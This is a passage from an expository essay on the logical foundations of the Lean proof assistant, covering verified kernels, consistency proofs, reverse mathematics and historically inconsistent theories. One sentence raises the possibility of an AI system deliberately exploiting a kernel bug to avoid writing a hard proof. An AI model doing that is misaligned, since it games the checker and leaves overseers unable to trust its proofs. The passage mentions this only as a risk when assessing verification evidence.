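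Breitner's first program justified each step of each check within a small system of set theory, a less ambitious goal than proving a checker correct once and for all. When it decided that two expressions were equal, it also proved that the sets they stand for were equal. When it worked out that an expression had a certain type, it proved that the expression's set was an element of the type's set. A user would have had a set-theoretic proof for every theorem, which is close to what Friedman asked for. The program handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner gave it up because the bookkeeping took too many computing resources.

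The checker that followed, con-leche, is written in Lean, and its proof covers every run. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the theorem. If con-leche accepts an environment, meaning the collection of definitions and theorems that a Lean project has built up, then that environment has a model in set theory similar to Carneiro's. Since `False` is empty in such a model, con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`.

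The theorem assumes that the set theory used in the model is consistent, a hypothesis de Moura states in words. Some hypothesis of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose Lean proved, without one, that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, so it could presumably check this proof too. The theory consisting of everything con-leche accepts would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

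The hypothesis can't be much weaker than the one de Moura describes. If con-leche accepts, given enough time and memory, whatever Lean's theory proves, then the theorem's conclusion implies that Lean's theory is consistent, and therefore, by Werner's translation, that ZFC with the scheme is consistent. Con-leche's hypothesis serves the same purpose as Harrison's extra axiom.

The theorem rules out any programming mistake in con-leche's checking code that would let through a proof of `False`. De Moura reports no loss of speed, with con-leche checking Mathlib in about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel and in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Breitner expected a verified checker to settle worries about nested inductive types, an addition to Lean 4 that Carneiro's thesis does not cover.

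The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still have a bug, as could the supporting software it runs with, including the library that handles very large numbers. So Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way to let a false proof through both programs, which de Moura considers very unlikely. Lean's most cautious setting runs con-leche, con-ron, two further independent kernels and the official one, along with a variant of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

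Faulty hardware remains possible, though repeating the check on a different machine makes it a small risk. The set theory could also be inconsistent.

### Whether the proof about con-leche is circular

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. The evidence for one Lean checker therefore comes from another, and both use the theory that a sceptic might doubt.

The proof is useless to someone who doubts the theory, since an inconsistent theory would also prove the theorem, even without the hypothesis. And if the hypothesis is false, the theorem guarantees nothing about con-leche.

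The proof is good evidence for someone who trusts the theory but worries about the code. A false theorem about con-leche would get through only if the kernel had a bug and the proof exploited it, which an ordinary mistake in a long proof is unlikely to do. An AI system might deliberately look for a bug to avoid writing a difficult proof, but Breitner has never seen one try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. Other people can also check the same proof with programs that share no code with the official kernel.

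The Isabelle/ZF proof that Bresolin and Mamino have in mind would remove the remaining dependence on Lean, because a different program would verify a Lean kernel in set theory. The proof would still need the scheme, or something equally strong.

### lean4lean

Carneiro's longer-running project, lean4lean, aims to verify a Lean checker. Its first part is a complete checker for Lean 4, written in Lean, that can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The second is a formal account of Lean's theory, with a proof that the checker implements it correctly.

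The verification has already turned up one bug in the kernel. Carneiro names inductive types, which users define by listing their constructors, as the largest remaining gap in the theoretical part. They were still missing from the consistency proof in August 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*), and lean4lean's code had copied the bug de Moura was reporting. In October de Moura expected the work to be complete within a few months. By 3 December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the theoretical part, but nobody had published it.

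Proving lean4lean correct would still add something to con-leche, because lean4lean's code follows the official C++ kernel very closely. The proof would therefore also be a careful check of the official kernel's design, whereas con-leche is a separate program that accepts the same proofs.

### One universe level at a time

Every Lean proof is finite, and once any variables for universe levels have been given values, it uses universes only up to some level *k*. Gödel's theorem does not prevent Lean from proving that this part of its theory is consistent:

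1. By Carneiro's argument, there is a number *m* such that ZFC with *m* inaccessible cardinals proves that Lean restricted to level *k* is consistent.
2. By Werner's translation, Lean can build a model of ZFC with *m* inaccessible cardinals, if it uses high enough universes.
3. So Lean proves that Lean restricted to level *k* is consistent.

This works for each *k*, but Lean cannot combine the results into one theorem that covers every *k*. Any proof of `False` would use only finitely many levels, so such a theorem would prove the whole theory consistent.

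The restriction to level *k* is also harder to apply in practice than in theory. A participant in a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive thought that if a proof of an arithmetical statement uses no universe above level 8, one could most likely translate it into ZFC with a fixed number of inaccessible cardinals. But he doubted that anyone could use Lean this way, because he thought the kernel relies on some of Lean's more powerful principles in ways that nobody can effectively measure.

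### Artemov's argument that consistency is provable

Like Lean, Peano arithmetic proves that any finite set of its own axioms is consistent, but not that all of them together are. In *Provability of Consistency*, the logician Sergei Artemov builds on similar facts to argue that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in Hilbert's sense.

Artemov starts from a single derivation *D* in Peano arithmetic. By a theorem of Tarski, Peano arithmetic cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences. But it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, and some such limit covers every sentence in *D*. Peano arithmetic can then prove that each line of *D* is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, *D* does not end in 0 = 1. The same method works for every derivation, so a program can turn any derivation into a proof that it does not end in 0 = 1, and Peano arithmetic can prove that the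 program always succeeds. Hilbert wanted a method for showing, given any derivation, that it does not end in a contradiction, and according to Artemov this is one.

One objection is that the argument is missing a step. Peano arithmetic proves "for every *D*, Peano arithmetic proves that *D* does not end in 0 = 1". To conclude that no *D* ends in 0 = 1, it would also need the principle that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory of this kind proves "if *A* is provable in this theory, then *A*" only when it already proves *A*, so Peano arithmetic cannot take this step.

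Another objection is that the sentence Peano arithmetic does prove is too easy to prove. Let *T* be any formal system with enough arithmetic, and let *D* be a derivation in *T*. If *D* does not end in 0 = 1, *T* can prove this by calculation. If *D* does end in 0 = 1, *T* is inconsistent and proves everything, including that *D* does not end in 0 = 1. This reasoning can be carried out in *T*, so *T* proves "for every *D*, *T* proves that *D* does not end in 0 = 1", whether or not *T* is consistent.

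Artemov can answer that his program never relies on the second case. It shows that each line of *D* is true, which is an actual reason to think *D* is harmless. This is fair, but the reassurance then comes from the method, not from the sentence proved. The method uses induction for formulas as complicated as any in *D*, so it will not persuade someone who doubts induction for such formulas.

A version for Lean would take a finished proof, find the highest universe level *k* that it uses, and attach a Lean proof that the theory up to level *k* is consistent. The attached proof would need higher universes than the original, so it would reassure only people who already trust those universes.

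## Which theorems would survive a failure of the foundation

A consistency proof for Lean covers its whole theory, but no single theorem depends on all of it, so a failure of the theory would damage some theorems more than others. If the theory were inconsistent, its proofs would not be evidence for anything, and a theorem would survive only if some weaker theory also proved it. If the theory were consistent but proved something false, some of its theorems would still be safe because of their form.

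### Consistent theories that prove falsehoods

If ZFC is consistent, so is the example from earlier sections, ZFC with the added axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. This larger theory proves that some number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 in ZFC, although no number does. It also proves by calculation that 0 does not encode one, that 1 does not, and so on for each number. These results never produce a contradiction, because a derivation is finite and can use only finitely many of them.

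Logicians call a theory sound if all its theorems are true, and sound for a particular kind of statement if all its theorems of that kind are true. The enlarged theory is consistent but unsound for statements of the form "some number passes this test".

### Why consistency is enough for universal statements

The enlarged theory is nevertheless right about every universal arithmetical statement it proves, as is any other consistent theory *T* that contains basic arithmetic. If *T* proves that every natural number passes a test that a program can carry out, then every natural number does pass it.

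1. If the statement were false, some particular number, say 731, would fail the test.
2. Running the test on 731 is a finite calculation, and *T* can reproduce it. So *T* would prove that 731 fails.
3. But *T* proves that every number passes, and therefore that 731 passes.
4. *T* would then be inconsistent. So if *T* is consistent, the statement is true.

The argument does not require the axioms of *T* to be true. Bresolin and Mamino remark that a proof in ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" would hardly persuade anyone that its conclusion was true. That is right for most statements, but a proof of a universal arithmetical statement should persuade anyone who thinks ZFC is consistent, even though they must then think the added axiom is false.

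This also explains why Hilbert cared so much about consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024), the "real" propositions in his scheme included universal statements that one can check for any given number. A consistency proof would have guaranteed that reasoning about the infinite never yields a false statement of that kind.

### Which famous statements are universal

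Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ. It is universal because one number can encode all four and a program can check the equation. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is also universal, because a program can check the finitely many pairs of primes that could add up to a given number.

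The twin prime conjecture states that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. If there were no such pair beyond some number *a*, a program looking for one would run for ever, and no calculation would reveal the failure. The Collatz conjecture is similar. It states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. A calculation could expose a sequence that entered a different loop, but not one that grew for ever.

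So a consistent theory could prove the twin prime conjecture even if the conjecture were false. It might prove that some pair lies beyond *a* without proving this of any particular pair, just as the enlarged version of ZFC proves that some number encodes a contradiction. To rule this out, the theory must be sound for statements of the form "some number passes this test". This is enough because a theory that proves the conjecture also proves, for each *a*, that some pair lies beyond it, and each of those statements would then be true.

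| Statement | Its form | What a proof in *T* needs from *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Goldbach's conjecture | Every number passes a test | Consistency |
| Twin prime conjecture, Collatz conjecture | For every number, some other number passes a test | Soundness for "some number" statements |
| The abc conjecture | For every ε, some bound exists that all exceptions stay below | Soundness for more complicated statements |

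A stronger theorem can depend on a weaker assumption about the foundation. A proof that every number *n* above a stated size has a pair of twin primes between *n* and 2*n* would establish the twin prime conjecture. The foundation would only have to be consistent for this result to be true, because the search for each pair would stop at 2*n*.

This distinction affects how much the relative consistency proofs for Lean establish. Carneiro's 2019 theorem is enough for a universal statement, which requires only consistency. The twin prime conjecture also requires Bresolin and Mamino's theorem and the belief that the set theory is right about arithmetic as well as consistent.

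### The Riemann hypothesis as a statement about divisors

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, so it does not look like a test on natural numbers. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave a version that does. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, and let H(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every *n* ≥ 1,

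σ(*n*) ≤ H(*n*) + exp(H(*n*)) · ln H(*n*)

For *n* = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H(12) is about 3.103, its exponential is about 22.27 and its logarithm about 1.132, so the right-hand side is about 28.32 and the inequality narrowly holds. For the prime 13 it holds easily, because the divisors add up to 14 and the right-hand side is about 31.0. The difficult cases are numbers with many small prime factors, such as 5,040, whose divisors add up to 19,344 against a limit of about 19,836. How large the divisor sum σ(*n*) can get for such numbers depends on how the primes are distributed, which is what the Riemann hypothesis is about.

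A program can only approximate the right-hand side, but if the inequality failed for some *n*, a close enough approximation would show it. The claim is therefore a universal statement that, for every *n* and every number of decimal places, the approximation to that many places does not reveal a failure.

Lagarias's proof of the equivalence relies on two results that Guy Robin published in 1984. Both compare σ(*n*) with the quantity *e*^γ · *n* · ln ln *n*, where γ is about 0.577.

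- If the Riemann hypothesis is true, σ(*n*) never exceeds Robin's quantity for *n* ≥ 5,041. Lagarias showed that his own limit is larger than Robin's, so his inequality holds from there on, and a computer checked the numbers up to 5,040.
- If the Riemann hypothesis is false, σ(*n*) exceeds Robin's quantity infinitely often, and by a definite margin. Lagarias's limit exceeds it by at most 7*n*/ln *n*, which is smaller than that margin once *n* is large. So his inequality fails.

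Someone who believes only that Lean's theory is consistent has to treat these two halves differently. Lean proves the Riemann hypothesis. If it also proves that the hypothesis implies the inequality, then it proves the inequality, which must be true because it is universal and the theory is consistent. Andrew Sutherland's derivation of arithmetical inequalities from the Riemann proof in Lean is a step of this sort. To get from the inequality back to the zeros of the zeta function, one has to accept that the other half is true, not just that some consistent theory proves it. This is a modest demand, since the argument is ordinary analysis that specialists have known for four decades. Someone who rejected it would still have the inequality for every *n*.

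### Reverse mathematics

If Lean's theory is inconsistent, the argument about universal statements no longer applies to it, but it still applies to any consistent weaker theory that proves the same theorem. Whether a theorem survives therefore depends on how strong a theory is needed to prove it.

Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman began in the mid-1970s, tries to answer this question exactly. Mathematicians usually show that an axiom is sufficient for a theorem by proving the theorem from it. To show that the axiom is also necessary, they derive it from the theorem, using a weak base theory. For example, Euclid's parallel postulate follows from the Pythagorean theorem and the other postulates.

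Reverse mathematicians work within second-order arithmetic, where every object is a natural number or a set of natural numbers. With suitable encodings, this covers real numbers, continuous functions and countable algebraic structures. A great many theorems are either provable in the base theory or equivalent to one of four axioms. The base theory and the four systems formed by adding one of these axioms to it are known as "the Big Five".

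| System | Sets of numbers that it provides | A theorem at this level |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ (the base theory) | Those a program can compute | The intermediate value theorem |
| WKL₀ | An infinite path through any infinite tree of 0s and 1s | Brouwer's theorem that a continuous map of a disc to itself leaves some point fixed |
| ACA₀ | Those definable by formulas about numbers | The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem |
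| ATR₀ | Those obtained by repeating such definitions along any countable well-ordering | Any two countable well-orderings are comparable |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Those definable by a formula that also refers once to all sets of numbers | Every closed set of reals is a countable set plus a set without isolated points |

All five are far weaker than ZFC, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the strongest is much more than necessary for most statements studied this way. Any universal arithmetical statement that WKL₀ proves can also be proved in primitive recursive arithmetic, the theory that many logicians identify with Hilbert's finitary reasoning. Any statement purely about numbers that ACA₀ proves can also be proved in Peano arithmetic. A contradiction in ZFC would not affect these theorems unless it could be reproduced in those much smaller theories.

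The method also identifies theorems that would fall, such as Chow's example, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which nobody could keep if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent.

A few theorems lie outside the Big Five, and some need stronger axioms. Reverse mathematicians also mostly study established theorems whose proofs they understand well, and these proofs are quite different from a new one that runs to a hundred thousand lines.

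### Friedman's conjecture

Friedman expected much more of theorems about finite objects. In *grand conjectures*, Friedman (1999) conjectured that every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement involves only finitary objects can be proved in exponential function arithmetic (EFA). EFA has the basic rules for addition, multiplication and exponentiation, and allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are bounded, as in "there is an *x* less than 100" rather than "there is an *x*". It is so weak that it cannot prove that repeated exponentiation, as in 2^(2^(2^…)), always gives a result. Avigad's paper on the conjecture, *Number theory and elementary arithmetic*, shows that EFA can still prove many theorems of number theory and combinatorics.

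Friedman admitted that nobody had carefully established the claim even for Peano arithmetic, though he thought that logicians who took the time to learn a proof always saw how to carry it out in that system. His own work also contradicts the conjecture if it is taken literally, because in 1998 the *Annals* published finite theorems of his that can be proved only with large cardinals. The conjecture is better read as a claim about theorems that people prove for reasons other than their interest to logicians.

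Friedman also conjectured that strong set-theoretic methods in such proofs are "fake uses", which can be removed by restricting the cited results to the cases the proof needs. For example, a paper on finite fields might cite the theorem that every field has an algebraic closure, but need it only for finite fields. He contrasted this with Hilbert's basis theorem, a general result about systems of polynomials. Earlier mathematicians had handled nearly all concrete cases without it, but with seriously different and harder arguments.

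Some natural-looking statements of arithmetic cannot be proved by arithmetic alone. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* gives the best-known example, a version of the finite Ramsey theorem that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed in 1977 to be unprovable in Peano arithmetic. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) describes a much stronger example from Friedman, an explicitly universal statement that implies the consistency of SRP, a theory that assumes cardinals well beyond those that Lean needs. If SRP were inconsistent, Friedman's statement would be false, whereas a contradiction in ZFC would give no reason to think Fermat's Last Theorem false. It remains controversial whether his examples belong to mainstream mathematics. He was looking for statements that depend on consistency in this way, which is a reason not to expect them often elsewhere.

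### What Fermat's Last Theorem needs

Wiles's proof is the standard test case because the published version relies on work that uses Grothendieck universes. These are sets so large that the usual operations of set theory never lead outside them. ZFC cannot prove that they exist, and for practical purposes they are the inaccessible cardinals of the previous section.

*Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, As Expected, Does Not Require…* (2023) reports that every number theorist, Grothendieck included, believed that one could avoid universes with enough effort. Colin McLarty did much of that work in *The large structures of Grothendieck founded on finite order arithmetic* (2011), which rebuilds Grothendieck's general tools in a theory that deals with numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those, and so on up to any fixed finite level. The theory can prove that any particular level exists,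 such as the twelfth, but it cannot prove the general statement that level *n* exists for every *n*. ZFC proves that statement and far more.

Some textbook constructions build an infinite sequence of objects and then use replacement, a strong axiom, to gather them into a set. McLarty avoided replacement by first finding a single set large enough to contain every step. He treated the very large structures as classes, in a theory that adds no new theorems about sets. Number theorists can therefore use the tools as before.

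He did not get down to Peano arithmetic, and wrote that estimates of this kind "are likely to be difficult". *Fermat's Last Theorem and Catalan's Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics* (2016) collects what is known about weaker theories. One theory weaker than EFA proves the theorem for some small even exponents, such as 4, 6 and 10, while another weak theory cannot prove it even for exponent 3. In *Number theory and elementary arithmetic*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Avigad (2002) judged that logicians were "a long way" from knowing whether elementary arithmetic could handle the machinery behind Wiles's proof. Avigad also pointed out that a proof can need infinite methods in another sense, because an elementary version might make sense only to a reader who recognised the infinite argument encoded in it.

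Together with the results of reverse mathematics, McLarty's work gives a rough picture of what different failures would cost:

| Contradiction in | But none in | What would still have a proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC with inaccessible cardinals | ZFC | Everything ZFC proves |
| ZFC | Finite-order arithmetic | Fermat's Last Theorem, on McLarty's foundations |
| Second-order arithmetic | Peano arithmetic | The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem |
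| Peano arithmetic | Primitive recursive arithmetic | Brouwer's fixed-point theorem |

### Why Lean's list of axioms is a poor guide

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms behind a theorem, but the list can overstate or understate how much the theorem assumes.

A theorem's axiom list often includes axioms the theorem doesn't need. Proofs in Mathlib use the axiom of choice freely, so it appears in the lists of many results that could be proved without it. Lean also derives excluded middle from choice, so a proof that uses only excluded middle from the library still has choice in its list. *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory* (2026) traces the history of this derivation, which needs some form of extensionality, the principle that things with the same content are equal. In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro notes that propositional extensionality, another of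 Lean's three standard axioms, came in through library lemmas about the maximum of two natural numbers. He avoided Mathlib because the list would otherwise have been uninformative.

The same paper shows how a list can make a theorem look far less demanding than it is. Its main theorem is:

```
theorem PSet.con_ZF (em : ∀ p : Prop, p ∨ ¬p) : Con ZF
```

The previous section showed that excluded middle is enough to prove ZF consistent in Lean, and Lean lists no axioms for this result. ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that ZF is consistent. Gödel showed in the 1930s that a contradiction in ZFC would yield one in ZF, so a ZFC proof that ZF is consistent would also prove ZFC's own consistency. Nearly every mathematician uses excluded middle daily, and the rest of what the Lean proof needs comes from rules built into Lean, which the list of axioms leaves out.

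Carneiro starts from Werner's trees, described in the previous section. Without any axiom of choice, they satisfy every axiom of ZF except, it seemed, replacement, which states that if a rule assigns one set to each element of a given set, the assigned sets also form a set. In Lean, a proof that exactly one tree fits a description does not supply the tree itself. The axiom of choice supplies it, so it was natural to expect that the theory without choice would be much weaker than ZF.

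But Lean has an exception to the rule that proofs do not supply objects. Given a proof that every descending path from some starting point ends, users can define a function by recursion along those paths, with values of any type. Programmers rely on this to show that their programs stop. Carneiro used it to build sets. For a set that he could only describe, he specified a tree of smaller described sets beneath it, and the recursion assembled the set from those below. The recursion never has to decide whether a branch exists, because it takes a union over all proofs that the branch exists, which is empty if there are none.

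Either this method produces every set that replacement requires, in which case the trees are a model of ZF, or it gets stuck at some stage of the set hierarchy. Carneiro proved that a stage where it gets stuck is itself a model of ZF, so ZF is consistent either way.

Carneiro expects that further universes would supply inaccessible cardinals, as they do when the axiom of choice is assumed, but he has not checked this. No one yet knows whether Lean can prove, without any hypothesis, that ZF is consistent.

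### Measuring the strength of a very long proof

Universe levels are a cruder measure, since a cap on them limits how many inaccessible cardinals a proof can use. But excluded middle and two universes above the propositions already go beyond ZF, so counting levels cannot show that a classical proof in those universes needs less than ZF, even if the theorem is elementary.

A finer measure would look at the kind of recursion a proof uses. Carneiro's construction works only because its recursion runs over a collection as large as the type of all his sets. Ordinary mathematics and programming mostly use recursion over small types. He asks whether ZF can prove the theory consistent if Lean's special recursion is limited to small types. Even if it can, the result would not apply directly to Mathlib, because Mathlib's proofs also use choice, which restores the theory's full strength despite that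 limit.

That leaves rewriting the proof in a weaker theory, as McLarty did for Grothendieck's tools sixteen years after Wiles's paper appeared. There is some reason to hope this could be done for the Riemann hypothesis. Matt Frank, whose message Avigad was answering, mentioned that Gaisi Takeuti had shown how to carry out the complex-analytic proof of the prime number theorem in Peano arithmetic. The Riemann proof also belongs to analysis and number theory, but it is far longer, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how strong a theory it needs. For now, the best guarantee is that Lagarias's inequality holds if ZFC with enough inaccessible cardinals is consistent.

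If someone found a contradiction in Lean's theory, the immediate question would be easier because it would concern one faulty principle, and developers could rerun the Riemann proof without that principle. Someone would still have to decide whether each failed step was a fake use of the principle in Friedman's sense, and replace those that were.

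## What reasons there are to believe the foundation is consistent

Lean's developers could repair a faulty theory, but its users would rather know how likely a fault is. Any consistency proof has to assume something further, so much of the evidence must be something other than proof. Proofs can still provide some evidence, and the best example concerns Peano arithmetic.

### Gentzen's proof for arithmetic

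The quickest way to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent is to observe that the natural numbers satisfy its axioms. Chow notes that theories much weaker than ZFC can carry out this proof. It assumes that every sentence about the natural numbers is definitely true or false, including sentences with long alternations of "for every" and "there is" that no calculation could settle. Most mathematicians accept this assumption, and so did Solomon Feferman, although he rejected the idea that infinite sets really exist. People who don't accept it can turn to Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof, which doesn't rely on it.

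Gentzen used ordinals, which continue counting past the natural numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The first ordinal beyond ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on is ε₀. Chow explains that one can write every ordinal below ε₀, even the infinite ones, as a finite list of lists. The empty list [] is 0, [[]] is 1, [[[]]] is ω and [[[]], [[]]] is ω·2. A program can compare two such lists by looking for the first place where they differ.

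The proof needs one principle about these ordinals, that no program can count down through them for ever. Starting from ω·2, for example, a program might drop to ω + 1,000 and reach ω a thousand steps later. It must then drop to some natural number, perhaps a million, and from there it can take at most a million more steps. Such a countdown always ends, though nobody can say in advance how long it will last.

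Gentzen's other idea, in the version Chow describes, was to replace truth with a game. A player has a finite list of sentences and wins by getting a correct calculation, such as 2 + 2 = 4, onto the list. If the player picks an "or" or "there is" sentence, they add one of its alternatives or instances to the list. If they pick an "and" or "for every" sentence, an opponent replaces it with one of its parts or instances. Gentzen went through the axioms and rules to show that the player has a winning strategy for anything Peano arithmetic proves. The ordinals track the game, and the countdown principle guarantees that it ends. The player has no winning strategy for 0 = 1, because it is false and allows no moves, so Peano arithmetic does not prove it.

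Primitive recursive arithmetic is enough for everything here except the countdown principle. Someone who doubts induction over arbitrarily complicated properties can therefore accept a single principle about programs instead. The resulting theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent but lacks most of its induction, so it is neither stronger nor weaker than Peano arithmetic. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, reports that most of classical analysis can be developed in theories that prove no arithmetical statements beyond those of Peano arithmetic, so these theories are also consistent if Peano arithmetic is.

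But the doubter still needs a reason to believe the countdown principle. Peano arithmetic proves it up to any particular ordinal below ε₀, but not for all of them at once, or it would prove its own consistency. The natural argument for the full principle uses induction on a statement about arbitrary infinite sequences, and someone who distrusts Peano arithmetic may distrust that too. Chow replies that rejecting this induction would also cast doubt on ordinary mathematics that relies on similar ones. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour used a far stronger induction to prove the graph minor theorem, and nobody seems to have rejected their theorem for that reason.

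Logicians have extended Gentzen's method to stronger theories. Rathjen's *The art of ordinal analysis* describes how they classify theories by ordinals that measure consistency strength. Sieg mentions extensions to strong subsystems of second-order arithmetic and of set theory, but these subsystems are much weaker than ZFC. Nobody has a proof like Gentzen's for the theory behind Lean.

### Theories that turned out to be inconsistent

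Several proposed foundations have failed. In the four best-known cases, someone found the contradiction within ten years.

| Proposal | Contradiction | What people kept or put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Gottlob Frege's logic, 1893 | Bertrand Russell, 1902 | Theories that restrict which sets exist |
| Alonzo Church's logic, 1932 | Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, 1935 | The lambda calculus |
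| Reinhardt cardinals with the axiom of choice, 1967 | Kenneth Kunen, 1971 | Slightly weaker axioms |
| Per Martin-Löf's type theory, 1971 | Jean-Yves Girard, 1972 | Universes that do not contain themselves |

Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic, and he assumed in effect that every property determines a class of the things that have it. Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction, because the class of all classes that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly when it is not. Frege had even argued that every expression in his system denotes something, which would have implied that the system was consistent. The contradiction did not affect arithmetic itself. Frege's derivation works without the faulty axiom if one assumes instead that two collections have the same number exactly when their members can be paired off, and this principle is consistent if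 second-order arithmetic is.

Church hoped his system would avoid the paradoxes in a new way, and thought it might be different enough to escape Gödel's second theorem. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, remarks that Church was right, because the system is inconsistent and therefore proves its own consistency. Kleene and Rosser were Church's graduate students at Princeton, and Kleene had been developing the theory of the positive integers inside the system for his doctorate.

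Rosser (1984), in *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus*, gives Haskell Curry's simpler proof from 1942. In Church's system a function can take any argument, including itself, so for any proposition *A* one can construct a proposition *C* that is equivalent to "*C* implies *A*". If *C* holds, then *C* implies *A*, so *A* holds. This proves "*C* implies *A*", which is equivalent to *C*. So *C* holds, and therefore *A* does too, whatever *A* is.

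Church then separated out the part of the system that deals only with functions, the lambda calculus, and proved it consistent (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Lambda Calculi*). The lambda calculus later became important in programming, and Lean's `fun` notation descends from it.

Rosser also describes contradictions that took longer to find. Curry proposed a theory of types for functions in the mid-1930s but did not discover until 1955 that its natural axioms were inconsistent. He repaired the theory a year later.

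Martin-Löf's type theory is the closest of these to Lean's. Its first version had a type of all types, which was itself one of the types. Martin-Löf, in *An intuitionistic theory of types*, sets out a version of Girard's paradox, which concerns orderings with no infinite descending chain:

1. Let *U* be the type of all such orderings. Count one ordering as smaller than another if it fits inside the second, below some element of it.
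2. This relation on *U* has no infinite descending chain either, so *U* is itself such an ordering.
3. Every such ordering *A* is smaller than *U*, because one can send each element of *A* to the part of *A* below it, and all these parts are smaller than *A*.
4. So *U* is smaller than *U*, which gives the infinite descending chain *U*, *U*, *U* and so on. This contradicts step 2.

The argument works only if *U* is one of the types that its own definition ranges over. Martin-Löf replaced the type of all types with a universe that does not contain itself, a change he called "drastic" because the theory lost much of its strength. Lean similarly avoids the paradox by putting a type like *U* in a higher universe than the orderings it collects.

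Reinhardt's axiom was an extension of set theory rather than a new foundation. Set theorists had been studying axioms that say there is a map from the universe of sets to some part of it. The map preserves the truth of every statement about sets but moves some sets, and the axiom is stronger the more closely the part resembles the whole universe. Reinhardt's axiom says there is such a map from the universe to itself, which *Kunen inconsistency* describes as the natural limit of this series. Kunen first found that such a map contradicts the generalised continuum hypothesis, as he recalls in *Platonism and Formalism*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. He then refuted the axiom using the axiom of choice alone. Set theorists went on studying axioms slightly weaker than Reinhardt's.

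People who knew the systems well found all these contradictions, and little mathematics outside the systems depended on the faulty parts. Frege's, Church's and Martin-Löf's systems failed in related ways, by allowing a collection to contain itself or a function to apply to itself. ZFC and Lean have rules that block this.

### What a century without a contradiction shows

Ernst Zermelo published the first version of the axioms of ZFC in 1908, and Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem proposed the main addition in 1922. Smith thinks that after decades of intensive study, with no contradiction found, it is "mere idle skepticism" to imagine that there is one.

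How much this record is worth depends on how likely people were to find a contradiction if there was one. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that ZFC is consistent or inconsistent, and that a century of work would expose a contradiction with probability *d*. After a century without one, the probability that ZFC is inconsistent should be:

(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

If *d* is 99%, this comes to about 1%; if *d* is 90%, about 9%; and if *d* is only 50%, about 33%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the strength of the argument depends on how good the search is.

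The strongest reason to think the search for contradictions has been good is that set theorists work with theories far stronger than ZFC. Any contradiction in ZFC would also be a contradiction in ZFC with measurable cardinals, which are much larger than inaccessible ones, and the stronger theory may well have others that are easier to find. The logician Jack Silver famously tried to refute measurable cardinals and never succeeded. The theory behind Lean is among the weaker of these theories, so people have partly tested it by testing much riskier ones.

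The record is weaker evidence against other kinds of contradiction. Most mathematicians use only a small part of ZFC, so their work hardly tests the rest. A contradiction might also have no short derivation, and until recently all proofs were short enough for people to write. Even for short contradictions, there is probably no easy way to rule them out. Chow considers a doubter who asks only whether Peano arithmetic has a contradiction of length less than *n*. Pavel Pudlák and others conjecture that in weaker theories the length of the shortest proof that it has none grows faster than any power of *n*. If so, for large *n*, a doubter who trusts only a weaker theory could rule out such contradictions only by checking a proof much longer than *n*.

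Reinhardt's axiom may also show that a contradiction can take decades to find. Kunen's argument needs the axiom of choice, so it left open whether Reinhardt cardinals are consistent without choice. McCallum (2026), in *Inconsistency of Reinhardt Cardinals with ZF*, presents a proof that they are not. If the proof is correct, this second contradiction was found 55 years after Kunen's. It may have taken this long because far fewer people have studied this theory than ZFC, but the delay is still a reason not to rely only on how long a theory has gone without a known contradiction.

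### Sets built in stages

The lack of any known contradiction would be more reassuring with an explanation of why the theory works. The usual explanation is a picture of sets as built in stages that go on without end. Carneiro used this hierarchy for his model of Lean.

On this picture, Russell's class is not a set. A set's members must come from stages before its own, so no set is a member of itself. Russell's class, which contains all sets that are not members of themselves, would therefore contain every set, and there is no stage by which all the sets have appeared. The picture therefore gives a reason for the restriction in ZFC beyond avoiding the known paradox.

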